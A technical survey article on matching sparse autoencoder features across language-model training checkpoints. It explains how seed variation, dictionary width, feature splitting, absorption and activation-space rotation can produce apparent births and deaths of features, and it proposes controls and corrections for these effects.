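# Dictionary size, feature splitting and absorption as confounds when matching features across training checkpoints

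## How features are matched across training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the long first stage of its training, makes many small changes to the model's weights. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Pythia, a family of small models built for research, has 154 public checkpoints per model, so anyone can load a model from the beginning, middle or end of its training. Most prominent open models have no public intermediate checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists LLaMA-3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 among the families without them. Research on this subject therefore relies heavily on small models.

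Researchers use checkpoints to learn how a model's features developed. If a finished model represents both "this text is a legal licence" and "this word ends in -ing", its weights do not reveal which it represented first, or whether one grew out of the other. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, argue that this history matters for debugging, editing and safety, because two features can occupy similar positions at the end of training while the one that formed early contributes far more to the model's performance.

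Researchers usually match features across checkpoints with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate, much simpler networks that express the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They train one SAE on each checkpoint, look for the same learned units in both, and interpret a unit without a counterpart as a feature that has appeared or disappeared. But two SAEs can divide the same activity differently, so a unit can lack a counterpart even when the model has not changed.

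### The sparse autoencoder

At each layer, and for each token, a language model produces an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers. Most of the work on checkpoints takes $x$ from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, an SAE with $m$ units computes

$$h_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_j \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_j\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(x)\, d_j .$$

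The first equation is the encoder. It takes the product of $x$ with a learned row $w_j$, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero. (Some versions leave out the subtraction of $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$.) The second is the decoder, which adds up the directions $d_j$ in proportion to the activations $h_j$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j(x)\Big].$$

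The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how hard. The directions $d_j$ have length one; otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening its direction to compensate. Stecher and colleagues drop the penalty and enforce sparsity outright with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero:

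$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 .$$

They set $k = 32$ and train 64 units for every dimension of $x$. The 64 is called the expansion factor, the total number of units $m$ is the dictionary width, and the set of units is the dictionary.

Each unit, with its activation $h_j$ and its direction $d_j$, is a latent. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and one or more latents may capture it. Many papers use "feature" for both, but the distinction is essential here, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) also draws it. Both loss functions reward any accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Neither contains a term for agreement with the model's features, and several quite different dictionaries can score about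 equally well.

### Three ways of keeping identity over time

To follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next, a researcher needs some rule for deciding that two latents are the same.

The most direct way is to train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and then match the latents. An early attempt was Inglis's *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week project for an AI alignment course in March 2024. Inglis trained SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-70M and reported that features could be matched between them, and that simpler features appeared early and more complex ones later. Stecher and colleagues use the same method on seven checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

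A second method carries one dictionary forward through training. Xu and colleagues start each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, then train it briefly on the new activations. Each latent keeps its index, so no matching is necessary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do something similar for finetuning in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, where they take a dictionary trained on the original model and finetune it along with the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) skips retraining altogether. It applies one fixed dictionary to every checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run and records the change in each latent's mean activation, $\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$. This approach misses any feature that has no latent in the fixed dictionary.

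The third way is to train one dictionary jointly on several checkpoints. The main example is the crosscoder, in which each latent has the same activation across checkpoints but a separate decoder for each one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares versions of these options on Pythia-160M, but applies them to the unembedding matrix (the weights that turn the last activation vector into a score for each token) rather than to activations. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed early ones badly. Thirty-two separate dictionaries reconstructed their own checkpoints, but they needed many more active latents, and the same latent number did not refer to the same latent across dictionaries. Dictionaries that spanned the checkpoints solved both problems but required many more parameters.

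When each checkpoint has its own dictionary, researchers must infer from the data which latents represent the same feature, and the typical error is to miss a match. When latents are instead matched by number, the opposite error is possible, because a latent can keep its number while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues observe this and call it "shifting". The rest of this section covers separate dictionaries, where it is easiest to see how a difference between dictionaries can be mistaken for a change in the model.

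### The matching procedure

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's encoder rows, and rearranging its decoder columns to match, gives an SAE that computes the same function with the same latents. Yet comparing the two SAEs index by index would show almost no agreement. A matching procedure has to undo any such shuffle, and it involves three choices.

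The first choice is a measure of similarity. Decoder cosine compares directions:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle .$$

It requires no text, only the weights of the two SAEs. Encoder rows would serve as well in principle, but *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* follows a proposal by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to identify features by their decoder directions. Activation similarity instead asks whether two latents fire on the same tokens with proportional strength:

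$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_s h_j(s)\,h_k(s)}{\sqrt{\sum_s h_j(s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s h_k(s)^2}} .$$

Here $h_j(s)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $s$, and the sums run over the tokens in the sample. Stecher and colleagues use the Pearson correlation $r$, which is the same expression after subtracting each latent's mean activation. The two measures are nearly equal for latents that fire rarely, but not for latents that fire often. For example, if two unrelated latents each fire with constant strength on a random half of all tokens, $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$ is 0.5 while $r$ is 0.

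Decoder cosine can also equal 1 while activation similarity equals 0, or the reverse. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents with the same decoder direction can fire on entirely different tokens, and two with perpendicular directions can always fire together. A claim that a latent "has a counterpart" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

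Next comes the assignment rule. The simplest is nearest neighbour: each latent in dictionary A takes the most similar latent in B. Several latents in A may then end up with the same partner. The stricter mutual nearest-neighbour rule accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) prefers it on the ground that it is the most conservative of the rules compared there. One-to-one matching considers all latents at once and picks the pairing $M$ with the greatest total similarity,

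$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(j,k)\in M} s(j,k),$$

subject to the condition that no latent has more than one partner. The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly.

SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) propose in *Mechanistic Permutability*, belongs to this family. It looks for the permutation of latents that minimises the squared distance between the weights of the two SAEs. For unit-length decoder directions, $\|d_j - d_k\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle d_j, d_k\rangle$, so on decoders alone this is equivalent to maximising total cosine similarity. The SAEs use a learned firing threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent, and the method's new step, parameter folding, multiplies each decoder direction by its threshold and divides the corresponding encoder row by it. This leaves the output unchanged but makes the decoder weights reflect the typical size of the activations, which grows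 from layer to layer.

Balagansky and colleagues built SAE Match to compare layers of a finished model, not checkpoints, but two of their findings apply to both uses. First, matches were poor in the early layers, where the average number of active latents differed greatly from one SAE to the next, and choosing SAEs with similar averages improved the results. A difference in sparsity settings alone can evidently spoil a match. Second, they acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one counterpart. Paulo and Belrose also point out that the Gemma Scope SAEs used in this work all started from the same random seed, which probably made matching easier.

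The last choice is the threshold. One-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal width gives every latent a partner, even a poor one, so a threshold is needed to separate real counterparts from leftovers. Stecher and colleagues accept a pair when $r \geq 0.5$. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports results for cosine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 as the primary one. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder matchings to select the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-part test with a variable threshold.

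The assignment rule may matter least of the three choices. Paulo and Belrose found that replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest-neighbour matching hardly changed the share of latents with a counterpart. However, they compared dictionaries of equal width, and the result may not hold where one latent has several plausible partners.

### When the activation space rotates

Matching features by decoder cosine requires a direction to mean the same thing in both sets of activations. Suvorikova and colleagues define the measure for two SAEs trained at the same location of one fixed model, where this is true by construction, but it may not be true between two checkpoints.

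Suppose the model's activations only rotate between an early and a late checkpoint. For every token the late activation is $x' = Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, and the later layers have adjusted so that the model's output is unchanged. If a dictionary fits the early checkpoint, we can rotate its encoder rows, decoder directions and decoder offset by $R$. Since $(Rw_j)\cdot(Rx) = w_j \cdot x$, each latent fires exactly as before, and the rotated dictionary fits the late checkpoint equally well. The activation similarity between each latent and its rotated copy is 1. Their decoder cosine is $\langle d_j, R d_j\rangle$, which can be anything from −1 to 1; a quarter turn in two dimensions makes it 0 for every latent. In that case, a researcher who matched by decoder cosine would wrongly conclude that all the old features had disappeared and new ones had formed.

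Directions also move in real training, though less cleanly. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares two vision models of the same size trained on different data. Their activations were highly similar on an index that ignores rotation, but the cosine between them was extremely low. Separately trained models are an extreme comparison, but directions can also move within a single model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) extracts the same separating direction before and after a round of reinforcement learning and finds a mean cosine of about 0.45 between the two versions. The activations barely moved at layer 1 (cosine 0.99) but moved a great deal at layer 28 (0.49).

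Directions also drift during pretraining, most strongly near its beginning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for traits such as sycophancy and finds less drift in Apertus than in OLMo-3. The paper attributes this to the first available Apertus checkpoint coming after 1.4% of the training tokens, when much of the movement is already over, compared with 0.2% for OLMo-3. For whole word embeddings, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes a long flat phase, a sudden approach to the final direction, and a plateau that Pythia reaches only after 100 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues report that decoder directions keep drifting even after a latent's meaning has settled.

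Stecher and colleagues find an even sharper contrast between firing patterns and decoder directions among their most persistent latents. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the firing patterns already correlate highly with the final ones, while the decoder directions are close to random relative to their final values. Part of that contrast must come from the method, because they selected these latents by matching firing patterns.

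One remedy is to estimate the rotation and undo it. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) does this for Pythia models of different sizes with a technique called orthogonal Procrustes, which runs the same texts through two models and solves

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W \text{ orthogonal}} \|X W - X_{\mathrm{ref}}\|_F ,$$

where the rows of $X$ and $X_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two sets of activations. The same calculation would serve for two checkpoints. It removes only a turn common to the whole space, however, and features that have moved relative to one another remain displaced.

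The other remedy is to match by activation similarity, which does not require the checkpoints to share a space. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces* (2024) uses activation correlation to match latents between different language models. Both checkpoints must process the same tokens, and the result depends on which tokens are used. Activation similarity seems clearly better for checkpoints that are far apart or early in training. Decoder cosine is more defensible between close neighbours late in training. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step moves the activations only slightly if gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough, but neighbouring checkpoints in the study by Stecher and colleagues are up to 40,000 steps apart.

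### Births, deaths, splits and mergers

Once the pairs are fixed, each latent receives a label. The definitions below apply to an earlier checkpoint $t$ and a later one $t'$.

- Stable: the latent has an accepted partner at the other checkpoint.
- Born: a latent is active at $t'$ and has no accepted partner at $t$. This is an apparent birth, whatever its cause.
- Died: a latent is active at $t$ and has no accepted partner at $t'$. This is an apparent death.
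- Split: one latent at $t$ has two or more accepted partners at $t'$.
- Merged: two or more latents at $t$ share one accepted partner at $t'$.

One-to-one matching can only produce the first three labels, so Stecher and colleagues' scheme has no category for splits or mergers. They join successive stable matches into a lineage, and a single missed match breaks it. If each transition wrongly lost 20% of the latents, independently of the other transitions, only about a third of the lineages would survive the five transitions from step 1,000 to the end of training.

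Three properties of dictionaries can generate these labels without any help from the model.

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another, as when a latent for month names is replaced by one for each season. The narrower latents carry much the same information. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* explains that they benefit the SAE mainly by lowering its sparsity penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues consider an idealised case where the narrower latents, or parts, fire on separate inputs, share the parent latent's direction and together reproduce its activation. The activation similarity between the parent and a part is then the square root of that part's share of the parent's squared activation. It is 0.71 with two equal parts, 0.5 with four and 0.45 with five. At a threshold of 0.5, one-to-one matching on activation similarity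 would therefore classify a split in two as one stable latent and one birth, but a split in five as one death and five births. Decoder cosine would be 1 for all five parts, so matching on it instead would give one stable latent and four births.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents its direction there instead. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that begin with L, which may fail to fire on "lion" when the dictionary also has a latent for that word. Absorption affects matching more subtly than splitting does. If the general latent loses a share $\varphi$ of its squared activation and is otherwise unchanged, its similarity to the intact version is $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, which falls below 0.5 only when $\varphi$ exceeds three quarters. Moderate absorption would therefore leave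 the general latent "stable" but apparently narrower, and if the specific latent is new, it would appear as a birth.

A dead latent never fires on the evaluation data, or fires below a stated minimum. Xu and colleagues exclude dead latents and those with negligible activity from their analysis. Stecher and colleagues count a latent as alive if its activation exceeds a tiny threshold on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sampled tokens (100 tokens). A latent that fires on 95 tokens at one checkpoint and 105 at the next can therefore count as a birth.

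### Two dictionaries from one frozen checkpoint

The same-checkpoint control directly measures how many births and deaths the procedure produces by itself. It involves training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint from different random seeds, then matching them as if they came from two different checkpoints. Since the model is identical, no feature can have formed or vanished, so every birth or death is false.

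In a toy example, two dictionaries have four latents each. Dictionary A has latents for numerals, commas, month names and question words. Dictionary B also has latents for numerals and commas, but it splits the month names equally between its other two latents, leaving none for question words. One-to-one matching by activation similarity, with a threshold of 0.5, gives the following.

| Latent in A | Latent in B | Similarity | Label |
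|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | Numerals | 1 | Stable |
| Commas | Commas | 1 | Stable |
| Month names | January to June | 0.71 | Stable |
| Question words | No accepted partner | – | Died |
| No accepted partner | July to December | – | Born |

The algorithm pairs question words with July to December because nothing else is left, but their similarity is 0, so the threshold rejects the pair. If A came from an early checkpoint and B from a late one, the model would appear from the table to have lost a feature for question words and gained one for July to December. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the error larger, because month names is then also counted as a death and January to June as a birth, and half of each dictionary appears to have been replaced.

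The control is informative only if it matches the real comparison in everything except the checkpoint, including width, sparsity, training data, similarity measure, threshold and seed policy. It should also be run at both checkpoints, because the rate of false births and deaths may change as the model trains. The rate can be high. With their double test at 0.7, Paulo and Belrose found counterparts for only 42% of latents between two dictionaries trained on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M. A turnover of 58% between two checkpoints, measured the same way, would therefore be no evidence that the model had changed. A higher turnover would be some evidence, but the control gives only the expected number of false births and deaths and can't identify which latents they involve.

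## Two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint from different random seeds

The 42% match rate on Pythia-160M comes from a same-checkpoint control in which only the random seed for the SAEs' initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The distribution of cosine similarities between matched latents has two peaks. Latents near the upper peak have a close counterpart that tends to fire in similar contexts. Paulo and Belrose call those near the lower peak orphans, because the Hungarian algorithm paired them with largely unrelated latents. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents where encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner, and 0.33 where they gave different ones. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B,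 the largest model they tested, only 30% of latents had a counterpart.

A blog post by EleutherAI, both authors' research group, describes what looks like the same Pythia experiment, with the same layer, width, number of tokens and two-part test, but reports an overlap of about 53% instead of 42%. Neither text explains the difference. This discrepancy is a good reason for a checkpoint study to run its own control instead of using a published rate.

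Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched latents only up to a point. In the post, adding a third seed reduced the share of latents without a counterpart from 47% to 35%. In the paper, about 35% of latents were still unique to one dictionary after nine seeds.

Many orphans are also easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, fired on characters inside longer words. In a checkpoint study, this orphan would look like a legal concept that the model had just learned. Orphans score lower on average, but a clear description is not evidence that a birth is real.

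### Width, sparsity and training length

EleutherAI found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider. At 131,000 latents, more than 30% had no consistent partner even under a looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, regardless of cosine similarity. One plausible reason is feature splitting, since a wider dictionary can divide the same activations in more ways.

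In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them, well above the rates for Pythia and Llama, but this test is easier because it ignores the encoder.

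They then repeated the experiment on three models, at three layers each. In seven of these nine settings, the stable share was lower with 65,536 latents than with 16,384. The exceptions were layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Some of the shifts were large:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
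| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Wider dictionaries are usually less reproducible, but the effect of width can reverse between two layers of the same model, so a control at one layer does not reliably predict the result at another.

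Reproducibility also depends on how sparse the SAE is and how sparsity is enforced. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more reproducible. At about 62 active latents per token, 81% of their latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with $k = 64$. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with the L1 penalty. Stecher and colleagues use top-k SAEs for their Pythia checkpoints, so their features probably vary more between seeds than they would with an L1 penalty.

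Training the SAEs for longer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in the main GPT-2 setting fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

Counting dead latents can also lower the overlap rate, because there is no reason to expect a latent that collapsed during training to have a counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore adds a filter to Paulo and Belrose's test, counting a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1.

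The choice of assignment rule again makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching and checked it against the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched latents were almost identical, with an intersection equal to 97.8% of their union. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's result, which also came from dictionaries of equal width.

### Which latents fail to reappear

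On GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

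Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, but a significant number of their orphans fired more often than latents that all nine dictionaries shared. EleutherAI interprets these frequent orphans as a sign that different seeds split or absorb features differently. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer SAE training increases absorption but also increases overlap between dictionaries. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but acknowledge that the available metric may not suit feedforward blocks.

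Unstable latents also contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because those fire less often. Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. A simple count of births and deaths gives both kinds equal weight, so weighting each latent by the variance it explains would probably make the count less sensitive to the seed.

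A latent with no match in the second dictionary can still lie in a part of the activations that the second dictionary covers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents approximated another dictionary's unstable latents almost as well as they approximated the first's. The unstable latents therefore seem to lie in a region that dictionaries from every seed cover but divide differently.

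A toy model shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was still recognisable. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

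In GPT-2, the unstable latents have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they occupy) of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have about three fifths of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so finding a new latent there is weak evidence that its feature is old. The paper presents shared subspaces as one mechanism of instability and does not claim that they explain every unstable latent.

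### Finding the same partner without finding the same feature

Encoder and decoder matchings can pair a feature with the same partner even when the two features are not very similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows this by comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the number of optimisation steps fixed. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs that apply the top-k limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token.

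| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, the mean decoder cosine between matched latents was only 0.454. With matches this weak, the share of latents counted as matched depends heavily on the threshold. On Pythia-160M at 50 million tokens, it was 62% at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. These dictionaries do not divide cleanly into latents with close counterparts and latents without them, so a checkpoint study using similar dictionaries could report very different turnover depending on the threshold it chose.

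This experiment does not isolate the effect of the random seed. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, so they probably shared a seed. If so, the difference in the amount of training data was enough on its own to prevent most strong matches.

Reconstruction quality would not have revealed the problem, because even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. A researcher who briefly trains an SAE on each checkpoint and checks only its reconstruction quality may therefore find large feature turnover between checkpoints that comes mostly from undertrained dictionaries.

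Even strongly matched latents may affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution at a given layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output, then did the same for its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

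Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. When Li shuffled the partners at random, none passed. Every pair that passed in the three main settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. Replacing the single partner with a combination of latents raised the number of passes only slightly.

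Li's cheaper test, which compares the contributions of the two latents before the later layers run, helps to explain these failures. The squared difference between them, relative to the size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the partner's activations to that of the first latent's. Even with the most favourable $r$, this cannot fall below $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore differs by at least 0.51, twice the permitted quarter, even if both latents fire on exactly the same inputs. Li added this test after seeing the main results, but it held up on new images and on a second sample of latents. With the cutoff at a quarter, it mispredicted the outcome for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in any setting, while a rule based on the two cosines mispredicted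 up to 86.

Li's percentages should not be applied to language models, but the formula is general. It suggests reporting decoder cosine and activation similarity together in the same-checkpoint control, where the activations cannot have rotated.

### Correcting the match rate between two checkpoints

Suppose that two dictionaries trained on the later checkpoint from different random seeds match on 60% of their latents. Only 45% of the latents in one of them have a partner in a dictionary trained on the earlier checkpoint. Counting the other 55% as births, meaning features the model learned between the checkpoints, would overstate the change, because 40% would have lacked a partner even if the model had not changed.

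A simple correction treats each match as requiring two things. The feature must have existed at the earlier checkpoint, and the dictionary trained there must have found it. Call the first probability persistence, $s$, and the second reproducibility, $p$. If the two are independent, the match rate between checkpoints is the product of their averages, so

$$\bar{s} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75 .$$

On this estimate, 25% of the features are new. Of every 100 latents in the later dictionary, 75 represent features that already existed. The earlier dictionary captures 60% of those, which gives the 45 matches, and misses the other 30, which therefore look new.

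Independence is a strong assumption. In general, the ratio equals

$$\frac{\overline{ps}}{\bar{p}} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,s)}{\bar{p}} ,$$

so it overstates persistence whenever the more reproducible features are also the older ones. Suppose half of the latents are common, with a reproducibility of 90%, and half are rare, with a reproducibility of 30%. The average is still 60%. At least two histories then produce the same 45% match rate:

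| History | Common features already present | Rare features already present | True persistence | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features form later | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Rare features form earlier | 67% | 100% | 83% | 75% |

The direction of the bias is uncertain and has to be measured. The first history seems plausible because a model sees fewer examples of a rare pattern and may take longer to learn it. The seed studies support one part of it, that rare latents are less reproducible. But the unstable latents on GPT-2 mostly concern spelling, and Inglis reported that simpler features appear early in training. If spelling features are among those simpler features, the bias could run the other way.

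Without independence, the two match rates only bound the share of features that persisted. At least 45% persisted, because every genuine match is a feature that persisted. At most 85% persisted, because the fall from 60% to 45% requires at least 15% of the features to be absent at the earlier checkpoint. The share of new features is therefore between 15% and 55%.

Researchers can narrow this range by correcting separately for common and rare latents. In the first history, the match rates between checkpoints would be 81% for common latents and 9% for rare ones. Dividing these by the groups' reproducibility rates, 90% and 30%, gives the right persistence for each group, and the average is the true 60%. This works only if reproducibility and persistence are independent within each group. Researchers can also train many seeds at the later checkpoint, as Gerasimov and colleagues did on GPT-2,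 and analyse only the latents that nearly always reappear. If one of these latents has no match at the earlier checkpoint, that is much stronger evidence of a birth, but the result covers only part of the dictionary.

All of these calculations also assume that dictionaries are equally reproducible at both checkpoints, which is doubtful early in training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, in effect a checkpoint at step 0, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable. If reproducibility at the earlier checkpoint were 50% instead of 60%, the same 45% match rate would imply 90% persistence, even with independence.

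## Dictionaries of different widths trained on the same model

A researcher must choose a dictionary's width before training it, and nothing in the model determines the right number. The seed experiments showed that wider dictionaries usually match each other less closely. A wider dictionary also divides some of a narrower dictionary's latents into more specific ones, combines others, and adds latents for features that the narrower dictionary missed. If the dictionaries at two checkpoints differ in width, all of these differences will look like changes in the model.

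### The discovery of feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model whose feedforward block had 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the smallest, one latent fired on base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues called this pattern feature splitting.

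The narrower latents corresponded to real differences in the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, a narrower latent fired on "the" in machine-learning text and raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The model made this distinction regardless of dictionary size, but the small dictionary had no separate latent for it. If the wider dictionary had come from a later checkpoint, a researcher who found that the new latent had a clear meaning and a distinct effect could easily conclude that the model had just learned the distinction, even if the earlier checkpoint already made it.

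Bricken and colleagues also found that latents at one width could both split and merge to produce the latents at the next, so the latents did not form a tree. They still conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise.

Later theory gives reasons to doubt that splitting reveals much about the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a split is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two. The training objective can therefore favour extra latents even when they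 were not fitted to the data.

The same ambiguity arose when Bricken and colleagues compared two models trained from different seeds. The median activation correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72. They suggested that some latents had low correlations either because the two dictionaries had split the same features differently or because the models had learned different features. In a checkpoint study, either explanation could also account for any latent without a partner.

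### New information and restated information

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether wider dictionaries contain new information or only restate what narrower ones contain. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty.

Leask and colleagues use a method called SAE stitching, which adds one latent's contribution from a wider SAE to the output of a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent repeats information that the narrower SAE already represents, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

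Decoder cosine was used as a shortcut because testing every combination of latents would take too much computation. A latent in the wider GPT-2 dictionary counts as novel if its cosine with every latent in the narrower one is below 0.7. This cutoff was chosen because latents below it tended to reduce the error and latents above it tended to increase it. On two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the same reasoning gave a cutoff of 0.4. A latent whose highest cosine is 0.5 would therefore count as missing from the narrower dictionary in GPT-2 but as present in Gemma. Using a single cutoff throughout a checkpoint study assumes that the appropriate cutoff stays the same between checkpoints of one model, which nobody seems to have checked.

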